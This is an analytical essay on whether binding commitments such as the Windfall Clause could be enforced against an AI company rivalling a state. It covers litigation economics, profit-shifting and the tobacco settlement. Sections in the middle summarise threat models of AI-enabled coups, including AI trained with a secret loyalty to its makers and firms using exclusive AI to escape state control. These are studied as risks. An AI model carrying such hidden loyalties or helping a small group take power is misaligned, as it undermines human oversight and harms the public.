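# Whether Legal Commitments Can Bind an AI Company as Powerful as a State

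## Legally binding promises and the steps needed to enforce them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to promise the public a share of their earnings from it, and some have promised to accept limits on how they build and release their systems. Such a promise is legally binding when another party has a right to enforce it, usually in court. Courts routinely enforce promises against companies, but those companies are nearly always much weaker than the state behind the court. An AI company that grew rich enough for its promise to matter might not be much weaker than the state, and by the time payment was due it could have the means to stop anyone from collecting.

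*Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, October 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would put 5% of its shares into a new fund. Investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake is worth roughly $50 billion. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline yet to be announced, the board may add another 2% of the shares. The promise is therefore largest when Anthropic is most valuable, which is also when the promise is hardest to enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Boston 25 News) reported that neither has settled how its plans for sharing wealth would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

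### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a much more detailed scheme. AI companies would sign a contract now to give away part of any extremely large profits they make later. The contract is between the company, called the signatory, and the distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity at large. The report sketches several possible distributors, including a grant-making fund run by experts and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

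The contract needs a definition of "extremely large". A shorter paper on the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), describes a windfall as profits that only a "fundamental, economically transformative" advance in AI could bring a firm, which is too vague for an accountant to apply. The 2020 report instead defines it as yearly profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The report uses a relative measure because AI might make the whole economy grow unusually fast, and a sum that looks enormous today could then look modest.

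A signatory owes an amount set by a schedule that works like income-tax brackets. The report's rates are only illustrative. The table below converts them into dollars using the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* figure for 2025, $118.35 trillion.

| Yearly profits as a share of gross world product | The same band in dollars (2025) | Rate on profits within the band | Owed by a company with profits of 2% |
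|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | up to $118 billion | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1–1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% | $10.7 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% | $236.7 billion |
| 10–100% | above $11.8 trillion | 50% | nothing |

Take a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product, or $2.37 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $118 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.07 trillion and 20% of the remaining $1.18 trillion. The total is about $247 billion, a little over a tenth of its profits. In general, if *p* is the company's profit as a percentage of gross world product, then between 1% and 10% it owes

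$$0.009 + 0.2\,(p - 1)$$

percent of gross world product, which for *p* = 2 gives 0.209%. The top rate of 50% applies only to the slice of profits above 10% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company getting there. In 2020 they could name one existing company in the second band, the Saudi state oil producer Aramco, and no company in history that would have reached the third.

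The amount owed depends heavily on how world output is measured. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives $118.2 trillion for 2025 at market exchange rates, close to the World Bank's figure. It also gives $210.3 trillion when output is adjusted for what money buys in each country. A profit of $2.37 trillion is only 1.13% of the larger figure, which would reduce the bill to about $72 billion. If a clause said only "gross world product", some $175 billion a year would be open to dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest naming a body such as the World Bank to supply the estimate, but the clause would also have to name the exact statistical series.

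O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company might sign because doing so would earn goodwill among employees, customers and governments, and would cost little at the time of signing. In their illustration, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and so of owing $488 billion a year (both in 2010 dollars). After discounting to 2019 and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the expected cost at about $649 million. (They discount by taking 10% off for each year; the usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives nearer $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the argument much.) By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in that one year.

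Promising to share a windfall costs a company little when it signs, because the payment is unlikely and far away. At that point it is an ordinary company, subject to courts like any other. It has to pay only if it becomes extraordinarily successful, and by then courts may find it harder to enforce the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to become less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so they treat the project as urgent.

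### Who can enforce a promise

Promises like these differ most in who, if anyone, can go to court over them.

A public pledge gives nobody a legal right to enforce it. A company that breaks one loses some reputation and perhaps some staff. The Giving Pledge, under which billionaires say they will donate more than half their wealth, is nonbinding. The agreement that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is also nonbinding. It encourages companies to set up internal controls and work with an outside auditor, and The National reported that it was labeled "morally binding".

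A contract gives the other party the right to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the non-binding Giving Pledge with the Founders Pledge, which legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds to charity when they sell their shares. The Windfall Clause would also be a contract, and the distributor could sue to enforce it. The line between a pledge and a contract is not always clear, because American courts have traditionally been generous to charities. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to donate can bind the donor even if the charity gave nothing in return and cannot prove that it relied on the promise. California and New York still require some actual reliance. A vague public announcement is much less likely to be enforceable than a promise to a named charity, because it is unclear who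 would sue.

A government creates a company by granting it a charter, which can include conditions that limit what the company may do. That government can enforce the conditions, in the United States usually through a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer. Shareholders can sometimes sue as well, but members of the public generally cannot, even when the conditions exist for their benefit. Drawing on the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, O'Keefe and colleagues write that attorneys general are usually the only people who can sue nonprofit managers for misusing funds, and that they have poor incentives to do so. Manne proposes a charter that gives an outside party a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them.

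A statutory duty comes from a legislature and applies whether or not the company promised anything. Regulators, tax authorities and prosecutors enforce it, and some statutes let injured individuals sue too. A tax on windfall profits would be the statutory counterpart of the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that companies might comply better with a tax, given states' resources and powers. They prefer the contract mainly because they doubt any government will enact a tax whose proceeds go to the whole world. A legislature can also repeal a statute, whereas a signatory cannot release itself from a contract.

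Anthropic's commitment of 5% of its stock to a new fund is closer to a pledge than to a contract, unless the governance terms it has said it will publish give someone outside the company a right to the shares. Shareholders still have to approve the fund, and Anthropic would wholly own it, so the promisor and the recipient would be under the same control. The company's co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Whether anyone could enforce that pledge depends on what they have signed, and with whom.

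### From a duty to a payment

Someone with the right to enforce a promise must still take several steps to get what was promised. Suppose a plumber repairs a boiler for an agreed price of $900 and the customer never pays. The customer has a duty to pay, and the plumber, unlike a disapproving neighbour, is a party able to claim. The plumber needs proof of breach, such as a signed quote and a bank statement showing no payment. The plumber also needs a forum, here the local small-claims court, which has authority over the customer and will hear the case. If the plumber wins, the court gives a judgment for $900. Many debtors pay at this point. If this one doesn't, the plumber returns to the court for collection, and the court can order the customer's bank to hand over the money or send an officer to seize goods. Where the promise was about conduct rather than money, the last step is compulsion,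 in which the court orders the party to do something or to stop, and can punish disobedience.

Even if a customer is far richer than the plumber they owe, the difference in wealth matters little when a court judgment is enforced, because the officer who collects the debt works for the state.

A claim under the Windfall Clause would have to go through the same steps, and each is harder.

The duty has to survive a challenge from the signatory's own shareholders, who might argue that the directors had no right to give away so much. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that under the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are registered, a court should judge the decision by its expected cost at signing, which was small. They also calculate that shareholders would have only about three years from the signing to sue. The 1% band serves a legal purpose, because a company that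 has made small payments for years will struggle to argue later that it never meant to be bound. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that judges may depart from precedent when a contract is this novel.

The distributor is the party that can bring a claim. It must still exist when the profits arrive, perhaps decades after the signing, and be willing to sue the source of nearly all its income. It must prove its claim from accounts that the signatory prepares. The court or tribunal must have authority over a company with assets in many countries. In the worked example above, the court would order the company to pay $247 billion, and would make a similar order the following year if profits held up. Collecting the money would then require banks, share registries and, as a last resort, police to obey the court against the wishes of a company that some of them might depend on.

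Enforcement fails if any one step fails. A distributor with perfect accounts still cannot enforce a promise if no court will hear its case or if banks ignore the judgment.

### If the rule of law does not hold

O'Keefe and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Any company that owed large sums under the Clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and it might use its money and technology to undermine enforcement. They give examples of three kinds of behaviour to fear.

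One way the company can avoid enforcement is to defeat any legal challenge to its actions, so that the court never rules against it. The distributor may bring a sound claim before an honest court and lose because the company has more and better lawyers, and possibly AI systems that argue better than any lawyer the distributor can hire. The prospect of a long case may also lead the distributor to settle for a fraction of the debt or never file.

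The company could also evade the Clause through loopholes or other means, for instance by moving profits into subsidiaries, paying them out as dividends or selling the AI systems that earn them. These tactics target the duty itself and the proof that it was breached. If the company has no windfall profits on paper, it does not have to defeat the distributor in court.

The last is bribery, threats and other manipulation, which can affect the most steps. The paper names four groups of possible targets, who together control most of the sequence. Lawmakers can change the law that creates the duty or take the case away from the courts. Witnesses provide the evidence, judges control the forum and the judgment, and law enforcement officers collect on the judgment.

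The distributor is missing from that list, although it may be the easiest target. It depends on the signatory's payments, and O'Keefe and colleagues would consider giving companies some influence over how the money is spent, to make signing more attractive. A distributor that has grown friendly with its donor can choose not to sue, and then none of the later steps begins. They also omit open refusal, in which the company loses in court, bribes nobody and declines to pay. That would be absurd for almost any company today, since officers would seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues follow the objection with a short list of safeguards, such as a careful choice of court and an ownership stake for distributors, and concede that the rule of law depends on factors far beyond their project.

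## How an AI company could come to rival a state

A company can defy a court only if it has some power that the court's officers cannot overcome. Different kinds of power interfere with different steps of enforcement. A company can have a great deal of one kind and none of another, but people who argue about AI companies rivalling states often treat power as a single quantity.

A company can use money to wear down an opponent in court, but money works mostly within the legal system, and a court officer can still collect from a rich company that loses. Influence over law goes further because it can remove a legal duty before anyone sues to enforce it. AI companies' political spending is one way of seeking such influence. Physical force could let a company stop officers from enforcing a judgment. Modern companies have almost no such force, although the East India Company had an army.

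A company can also gain power by controlling something others cannot do without, as when one firm owns the only bridge into a town. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that this kind of control is most dangerous when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, would struggle to replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and cannot get those decisions reviewed. Size is not one of the conditions, so a small company could meet all four, while a very large one with good competitors might meet none.

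Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments can still coerce and regulate, while a handful of AI companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The claim that a company "rivals a state" means little until someone specifies which kind of power and which state.

### Revenue, GDP and taxes

Popular rankings that place companies among countries usually compare a company's revenue with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). This overstates the company's relative size because revenue counts all of its sales, while GDP counts only value added, which is what each producer sells minus what it buys from other producers.

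Anthropic shows how large the difference between revenue and value added can be. The company had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. For every $100 customers paid, Anthropic therefore spent about $57 on computing, much of it bought from other companies. A cloud provider such as Amazon also counts its part of the $57 as revenue, as does the chip maker that sold Amazon the processors, but GDP includes the $100 only once. By this rough estimate, Anthropic's own value added was less than $15 billion.

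Market value is an even worse match for GDP. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. That valuation is investors' guess about all the company's future profits, whereas GDP is one year's output. A government also can't spend its country's GDP, most of which belongs to other people.

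Tax revenue is a fairer comparison because it is the money a government receives each year and can decide how to spend. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the same nine months of 2025 as $2.545 billion, and Mint gives $4.59 billion for the full year. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35.3 billion. Kenya, with more than 50 million people, collects roughly $20 billion a year in taxes. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion, nearly 150 times Anthropic's revenue.

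The company figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator, and a company is legally liable for serious misstatements in such a document. But figures for part of a year are normally unaudited, and the two government totals are approximate. Neither limitation could change the conclusion that Anthropic takes in more money than a mid-sized African state but only a tiny fraction of what the US government does.

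Even that overstates what Anthropic can spend freely. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Anthropic would reach the Windfall Clause's threshold of 1% of world output only if its revenue rose more than thirtyfold and were all profit. But its revenue for those nine months was thirteen times that of a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that this growth could slow.

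### How a leader could outgrow everyone else

On ordinary trends, no AI company will have as much money as a large state for a long time. The case for expecting otherwise is that AI could change how growth works. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument in its 2025 piece *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He calls the piece speculative, and it is mainly about countries rather than companies.

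Recent economic growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their economies never changes, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this to change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate mental work and, with robots, physical work. Output could then buy more workers, in the form of chips and machines, and those workers would produce more output to buy still more workers. The growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger.

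Davidson's simplified model makes the growth rate proportional to output *Y*, so that

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose two economies follow this rule without trading, and start with outputs of 60 and 40. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached only 60. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, and the leader produces 98% of the total. The leader has attacked nobody and broken no rule.

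The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which no economy can do, so at best it describes growth only until physical limits slow it. Output would also have to double every couple of years for the effect to matter. Davidson thinks doubling in weeks may eventually be possible, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

He considers several objections. One is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is of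 course 200%. But the ratio of American output to everyone else's is one to three, and multiplying that by eight gives 73%.)

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised steps in several countries, and cutting off trade would be very expensive. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. That country might then win favourable terms by threatening to break off trade.

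The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. They can take its products apart, hire its staff or train their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. Some evidence suggests that this last kind of copying already happens. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and adds that these customers probably include other AI developers training models on Claude's answers. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The speed of copying may depend on how good the followers' AI is. Human engineers might need months to take apart a product that the leader's AI replaces in weeks, but a follower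 with nearly equal AI could keep up.

Davidson also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the solar energy available in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the earth.

### Whether one company could do it alone

In an appendix, Davidson applies the argument to a single company. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, then protect its lead by buying up most of the world's computing capacity, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

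But output also needs factories, vehicles and machines, and Davidson puts the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion. No company could buy more than half of that. It would have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a rival caught up. Davidson assumes, generously by his own account, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If the machines doubled every month, the company would have

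$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

which is more than everyone else put together. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table works out other cases from the same starting point, holding the rest of the world at $400 trillion.

| Time the machines take to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
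| 1 month | $512 trillion | just under 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | about 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | about 8½ years |

Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI (the bottom row). On that estimate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for most of a decade. He later added a note that he now finds faster doubling more plausible, because the relevant AI is the kind that would exist after AI systems had rapidly improved their own software. He considers it "plausible" but "unlikely" that one company would outgrow the world.

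Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, a sum close to Davidson's $1 trillion. But almost all of it pays for computing, much of which other companies own, and the data centres involved cannot build more data centres. Mint reports that only about half of the total falls due by 2030.

Davidson argues that a company has one advantage over a country because it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a country's businesses will compete to sell its inventions abroad. Control of Anthropic, for example, is concentrated in its seven founders, who share a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question.

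Davidson also discusses the danger that a bloc that had outgrown the world might split, with one part then outgrowing the other. He answers that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. A company trying to outgrow its own country would be such a part, so the argument for a single company works only if that government is absent, deceived or persuaded. Davidson acknowledges that the company would have to outgrow its country "without government intervention".

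### Keeping the best systems for internal use

A company might become dangerous to a state without having half the world's machines. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a shorter route in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She starts from the fact that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that customers can swap one product for another.

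But if AI begins to do most AI research, the same few months' lead could mean a very large difference in ability. As a hypothetical example, if research ran ten times faster than now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader would then have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

The company could sell that AI, and police forces and armies might come to rely on it alone for protection against threats that the same technology had created. It could instead keep the AI for itself. Cotra considers it plausible that a company with exclusive use of such systems could rapidly develop weapons that posed a real threat to the US military. Outsiders might not know, because few of them can test a model that isn't for sale. She would like the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally,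 and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone independent would have to check that companies met both requirements.

A government can unintentionally widen the gap between the AI systems a company has and those everyone else can use. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The government was worried about misuse, but if every release were restricted this way, the developer would remain the main user of its best system for longer.

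*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use such a system to seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI could remove that check if it did the same work and was loyal to the person at the top. Whoever trained the AI could also give it a secret loyalty that buyers would struggle to detect. The paper's third risk is exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, weapons design and hacking, which is the closest to Cotra's scenario.

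They think that heads of state and military officials are likely plotters, as are the leaders of AI projects, so the danger does not always come from a company. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025), an interview with Davidson, distinguishes "self-built hard power", where a private group creates its own armed forces run by AI, from the takeover of an existing army and the gradual dismantling of checks by elected leaders. Only self-built hard power would give a company physical force without help from inside the government. It is also the route that needs factories, which are hard to hide.

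### The company is always somewhere

The most direct objection to the idea that an AI company could rival a state is that the company operates on some state's territory. That state can locate its data centres, which draw electricity from a grid that a public authority oversees, and can arrest its executives.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding, but it shut the models off for everyone that night. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use the models again, and it lifted the controls on June 30.

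So a single department could stop a leading AI company from selling its best products within hours, without a judge. But the company wanted to obey the law, so the episode shows little about how a company that had decided to resist would act. An order against distribution would also affect a company much less if it sold nothing and kept its best system to itself.

A government could restrict the inputs an AI company needs. Anthropic buys or rents computing from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX and others, and a state could order any of them to stop. Chesterman points to American export controls on advanced chips as proof that Washington can limit who builds frontier systems. He also shows how easily such power can lapse. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of some models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained system. The next administration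 declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on chips. Governments can also regulate access to electricity. Ireland's energy regulator, for instance, has adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid. But Marciniak notes that a few very large buyers can affect how a grid is planned while remaining free to choose another jurisdiction.

A company's dependence on its staff may be the first check on its power to weaken. Employees can resign, report crimes or obey a court order against their employer's wishes. Anthropic reported that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Writing code is far from running a company without people, but each job that AI takes over leaves one fewer employee who might refuse to cooperate.

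Another reply is that a company that got rich would make its government rich too. If the United States taxed all $2.37 trillion of the company's profits in the Windfall Clause example at its 21% corporate rate, it would collect nearly $500 billion a year, about twice what the company would owe under the Clause. A state could also own part or all of the companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls for the government to take them over. President Trump told TIME that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a second-hand report in CoinGape, a minor outlet (*Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The precedent is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. That deal gave the government no board seat, so a similar stake would bring income without much control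 and would give the government a reason to want the company's profits high.

A state can use force as a last resort, and Davidson expects that a government would have very strong security reasons to step in if it saw a company building up industrial might.

### What each side needs to be true

To escape its government's control entirely, a company would need a lead that grew faster than rivals could copy it, and would have to turn that lead into machines or weapons before it ran out. Officials would also have to notice too late or decide not to act. Davidson's route looks unlikely mainly because of the doubling times it needs. Cotra's route needs far less physical capital, since a few weapons or a successful cyberattack might deter a government from seizing anything. She doesn't estimate how much less, which is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

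The territorial reply works only if the government knows what the company has built, is willing to act on it, and can act without relying on the company's own systems. If the army's planning, the treasury's computers and the police's evidence all ran on one company's AI, owning the land under the data centre would help the government much less. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Claude is some early evidence of how a government treats a supplier it finds useful. Having several equally good suppliers would help the government a great deal, so the gap of a few months that now separates the leading companies matters for enforcement as well as for competition.

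The reply is also much stronger for some states than for others. As Chesterman stresses, the chips, cloud services and leading developers are in a few jurisdictions. The United States is the most important of these. Kenya could fine or ban an American AI company, but it has no company data centre to seize and no chip supply to cut off. The same is true of most countries. A distributor collecting a windfall on behalf of humanity would therefore depend on the US government to enforce the debt, and that government could tax the same profits and keep the money.

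## Contracts against a party that can outspend everyone in court

Even if the distributor finds a competent court, nobody bribes or threatens anyone, and the company obeys every judgment against it, the company may still avoid paying. It can hire as many lawyers as it likes to find a reason why it owes nothing.

In a 2020 critique of the Windfall Clause, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a signatory making $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for that year alone. The Clause's drafters have far less to spend because they must work long before any windfall, which may never come. Leike compared the $10 trillion with a drafting budget of $10 million, which he considered insanely high, and called the resulting 1:1,000,000 the legal offense/defense ratio.

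Leike said that he had made the numbers up, and $10 trillion is too high for the Clause as the 2020 report sketched it. At the report's illustrative rates and 2025 world output, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe just under $2 trillion, so the ratio for one year is nearer 1:200,000. But a ruling that voided the Clause would also free the company from paying in later years, and over five years at that level of profit the stake would be about $10 trillion.

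Leike then looked for real lawsuits this lopsided. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two people in 1990 for handing out leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They got no legal aid, represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. The judge upheld some of their claims but ordered them to pay £40,000. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they hadn't had a fair trial. McDonald's spent less than 1,000 times as much as the defendants, and Leike doubts that courts have ever decided a case with a much larger gap, because the richer side can probably keep such a dispute out of court.

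Leike's ratio compares the cost of drafting a contract with the cost of attacking it years later, whereas the McLibel figures compare what two sides spent on one lawsuit. A distributor that can raise money after the dispute begins isn't limited to the drafters' $10 million.

### How the tobacco settlement has held up

Leike's other case was the American tobacco litigation. He wrote that the companies lost and a court sentenced them to pay $206 billion over 25 years, while the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. Both sides spent heavily, so he concluded that the case was far from his ratio.

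In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their payments over the first 25 years were estimated at $206 billion, according to *Tobacco Settlement*, a 2001 report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. The companies owe a payment every year for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States.

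The $8 billion comes from the lawsuits brought by Mississippi, Florida and Texas, which had settled separately. Arbitrators awarded their lawyers $8.1 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. This was a reward for winning, and the lawyers' own spending could be far smaller. The arbitrators gave each legal team 10% of what its state had won, then applied a multiplier for difficulty, which reached 3.5 for Mississippi, the first state to sue. Oklahoma's private lawyers spent $3.9 million on litigation expenses and received $250 million, according to News On 6's *Private attorneys to get $250 million for their work*. The $3.9 million presumably leaves out the working time of their team of 244 people. Still, a few million dollars in expenses was enough to take a case against the industry through to a settlement, though the lawyers had the advantage of representing a state government, which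 a charity's lawyers wouldn't have.

The tobacco companies' base payments through 2025 come to more than $204 billion before adjustments, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculates that the states and territories in the agreement received $171.2 billion, or about 84% of that amount. Some of the gap exists because the contract reduces payments when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, and American consumption dropped by more than half between 1998 and 2019. The contract also raises payments by at least 3% a year for inflation.

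Another part of the gap comes from money the companies have withheld. The agreement lets them pay less if they lose business to cigarette makers that didn't sign, unless a state has diligently enforced a law against those makers. Since 2003 most of the companies have used this provision to hold back payments or put them in escrow until the dispute is resolved. Arbitrators didn't rule on the claims for 2003 until 2013, when they found that nine states had enforced their laws and six had not. Massachusetts settled seven years of disputes for $600 million in 2024, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. In 2025 Washington State settled with Philip Morris for $66 million, according to The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris*, but that agreement resolves claims only through 2015.

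So one complicated adjustment clause delayed payments by a decade or more, although nobody disputed that the contract was binding. The states could wait because they had built a permanent organisation to enforce it. A centre run by the National Association of Attorneys General represents them in arbitrations, monitors the companies' compliance and argues their case before the independent auditor who checks the payments. This work protects payments of about $6 billion a year. The company in the earlier example, with profits of 2% of world output, would owe roughly forty times as much.

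### Who pays for the other side's lawyers

Leike's argument assumes that each extra dollar improves the company's chances, but at some point it probably stops doing so. A judge can read only so many briefs. Once both sides have excellent lawyers and have gone through the evidence, the contract's wording and the judge probably matter more than the next billion dollars. The McLibel defendants never reached that point, since they couldn't afford plane tickets for some of their witnesses. This objection is weaker when the company is searching for loopholes, because it needs to find only one, and each new team of lawyers or AI system may try something the last one missed.

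The spending may also be less lopsided than Leike assumes. The beneficiaries would lose whatever the company saved by escaping the contract, so together they have as much reason to spend on litigation as it does. But they would struggle to act on that shared interest because each person's share would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If the world's eight billion people shared the $247 billion in the earlier example, each would get about $30. A single claimant with the whole claim and the money to pursue it would solve this problem. The Windfall Clause's distributor is such a claimant in principle, but its managers wouldn't keep what they recovered, and it might have almost no income until it won.

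*The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that the contract should make the company pay the distributor's legal fees (fee-shifting) and give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in litigation. The tobacco companies accepted fee-shifting and had to pay New York's lawyers $625 million on top of the state's $25 billion share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Lawyers Awarded $625 Million in Fees by Tobacco Arbitration Panel* (2001). But the 1998 settlement capped the industry's payments for such fees at $500 million a year.

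A simple model shows how much these replies depend on what the claimant stands to gain. In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let the company have a stake of *V*₁ and spend *x*₁, and let the claimant have a stake of *V*₂ and spend *x*₂. The company chooses its spending to maximise

$$\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}\,V_1 - x_1$$

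and the claimant does the same with its own stake. Each side stops when another dollar spent adds exactly a dollar of expected gain, which gives

$$V_1x_2 = (x_1+x_2)^2 = V_2x_1$$

Spending is therefore proportional to stakes, and the company wins with probability

$$\frac{V_1}{V_1+V_2}$$

The table applies this to a claim for $247 billion. The claimant's stake is whatever share of the recovery it keeps.

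| Share of the recovery the claimant keeps | Claimant's chance of winning | Claimant spends | Company spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | $62 billion | $62 billion |
| A tenth | 9% | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| A thousandth | 0.1% | about $247,000 | about $247 million |

When the claimant keeps a thousandth of what the company owes, the company spends about that much and almost always wins. It doesn't need the trillions that Leike imagined, because winning costs little against a weakly motivated opponent.

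Fee-shifting helps little unless the company refunds nearly all of the claimant's costs. If the company refunds a fraction *s* of those costs, win or lose, the claimant behaves as though its stake were *V*₂/(1 − *s*). A 90% refund raises the chance of the claimant who keeps a thousandth from 0.1% to only about 1%. Raising it to 50% would take a 99.9% refund. With a full refund the claimant would have no reason to stop spending, so a real contract would need a cap like the tobacco companies'.

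This result comes from a model, not data, and the model's worst simplification is that it ignores who is right. A claimant with a signed contract has the same chance as one with no contract if they spend the same amount. If clear wording made each of the claimant's dollars count a thousand times as much as the company's, even the claimant who keeps a thousandth would have a 50% chance. Clear wording could have that large an effect, but nobody has measured it.

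The tobacco cases suggest that the formula underestimates a plaintiff's chances against a richer opponent. It predicts that lawyers working for a tenth of the recovery would win about one time in eleven. Mississippi's multiplier raised their share to about 35%, at which the formula still predicts a win only about one time in four. Yet all fifty states ended up with a settlement. This doesn't refute the formula, because the states had large stakes of their own and were governments with a sympathetic case, but it does suggest that the merits matter a lot.

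### Moving the profits

The company could instead arrange its affairs so that it owes nothing. As evidence that companies already do this, Leike says the big internet companies "pay hardly any taxes", which exaggerates a real tactic. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted a little over a third of their foreign profits into tax havens in 2015, which cost governments about a tenth of corporate tax revenue. In a typical arrangement, a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns a patent and charges the rest of the group for using it.

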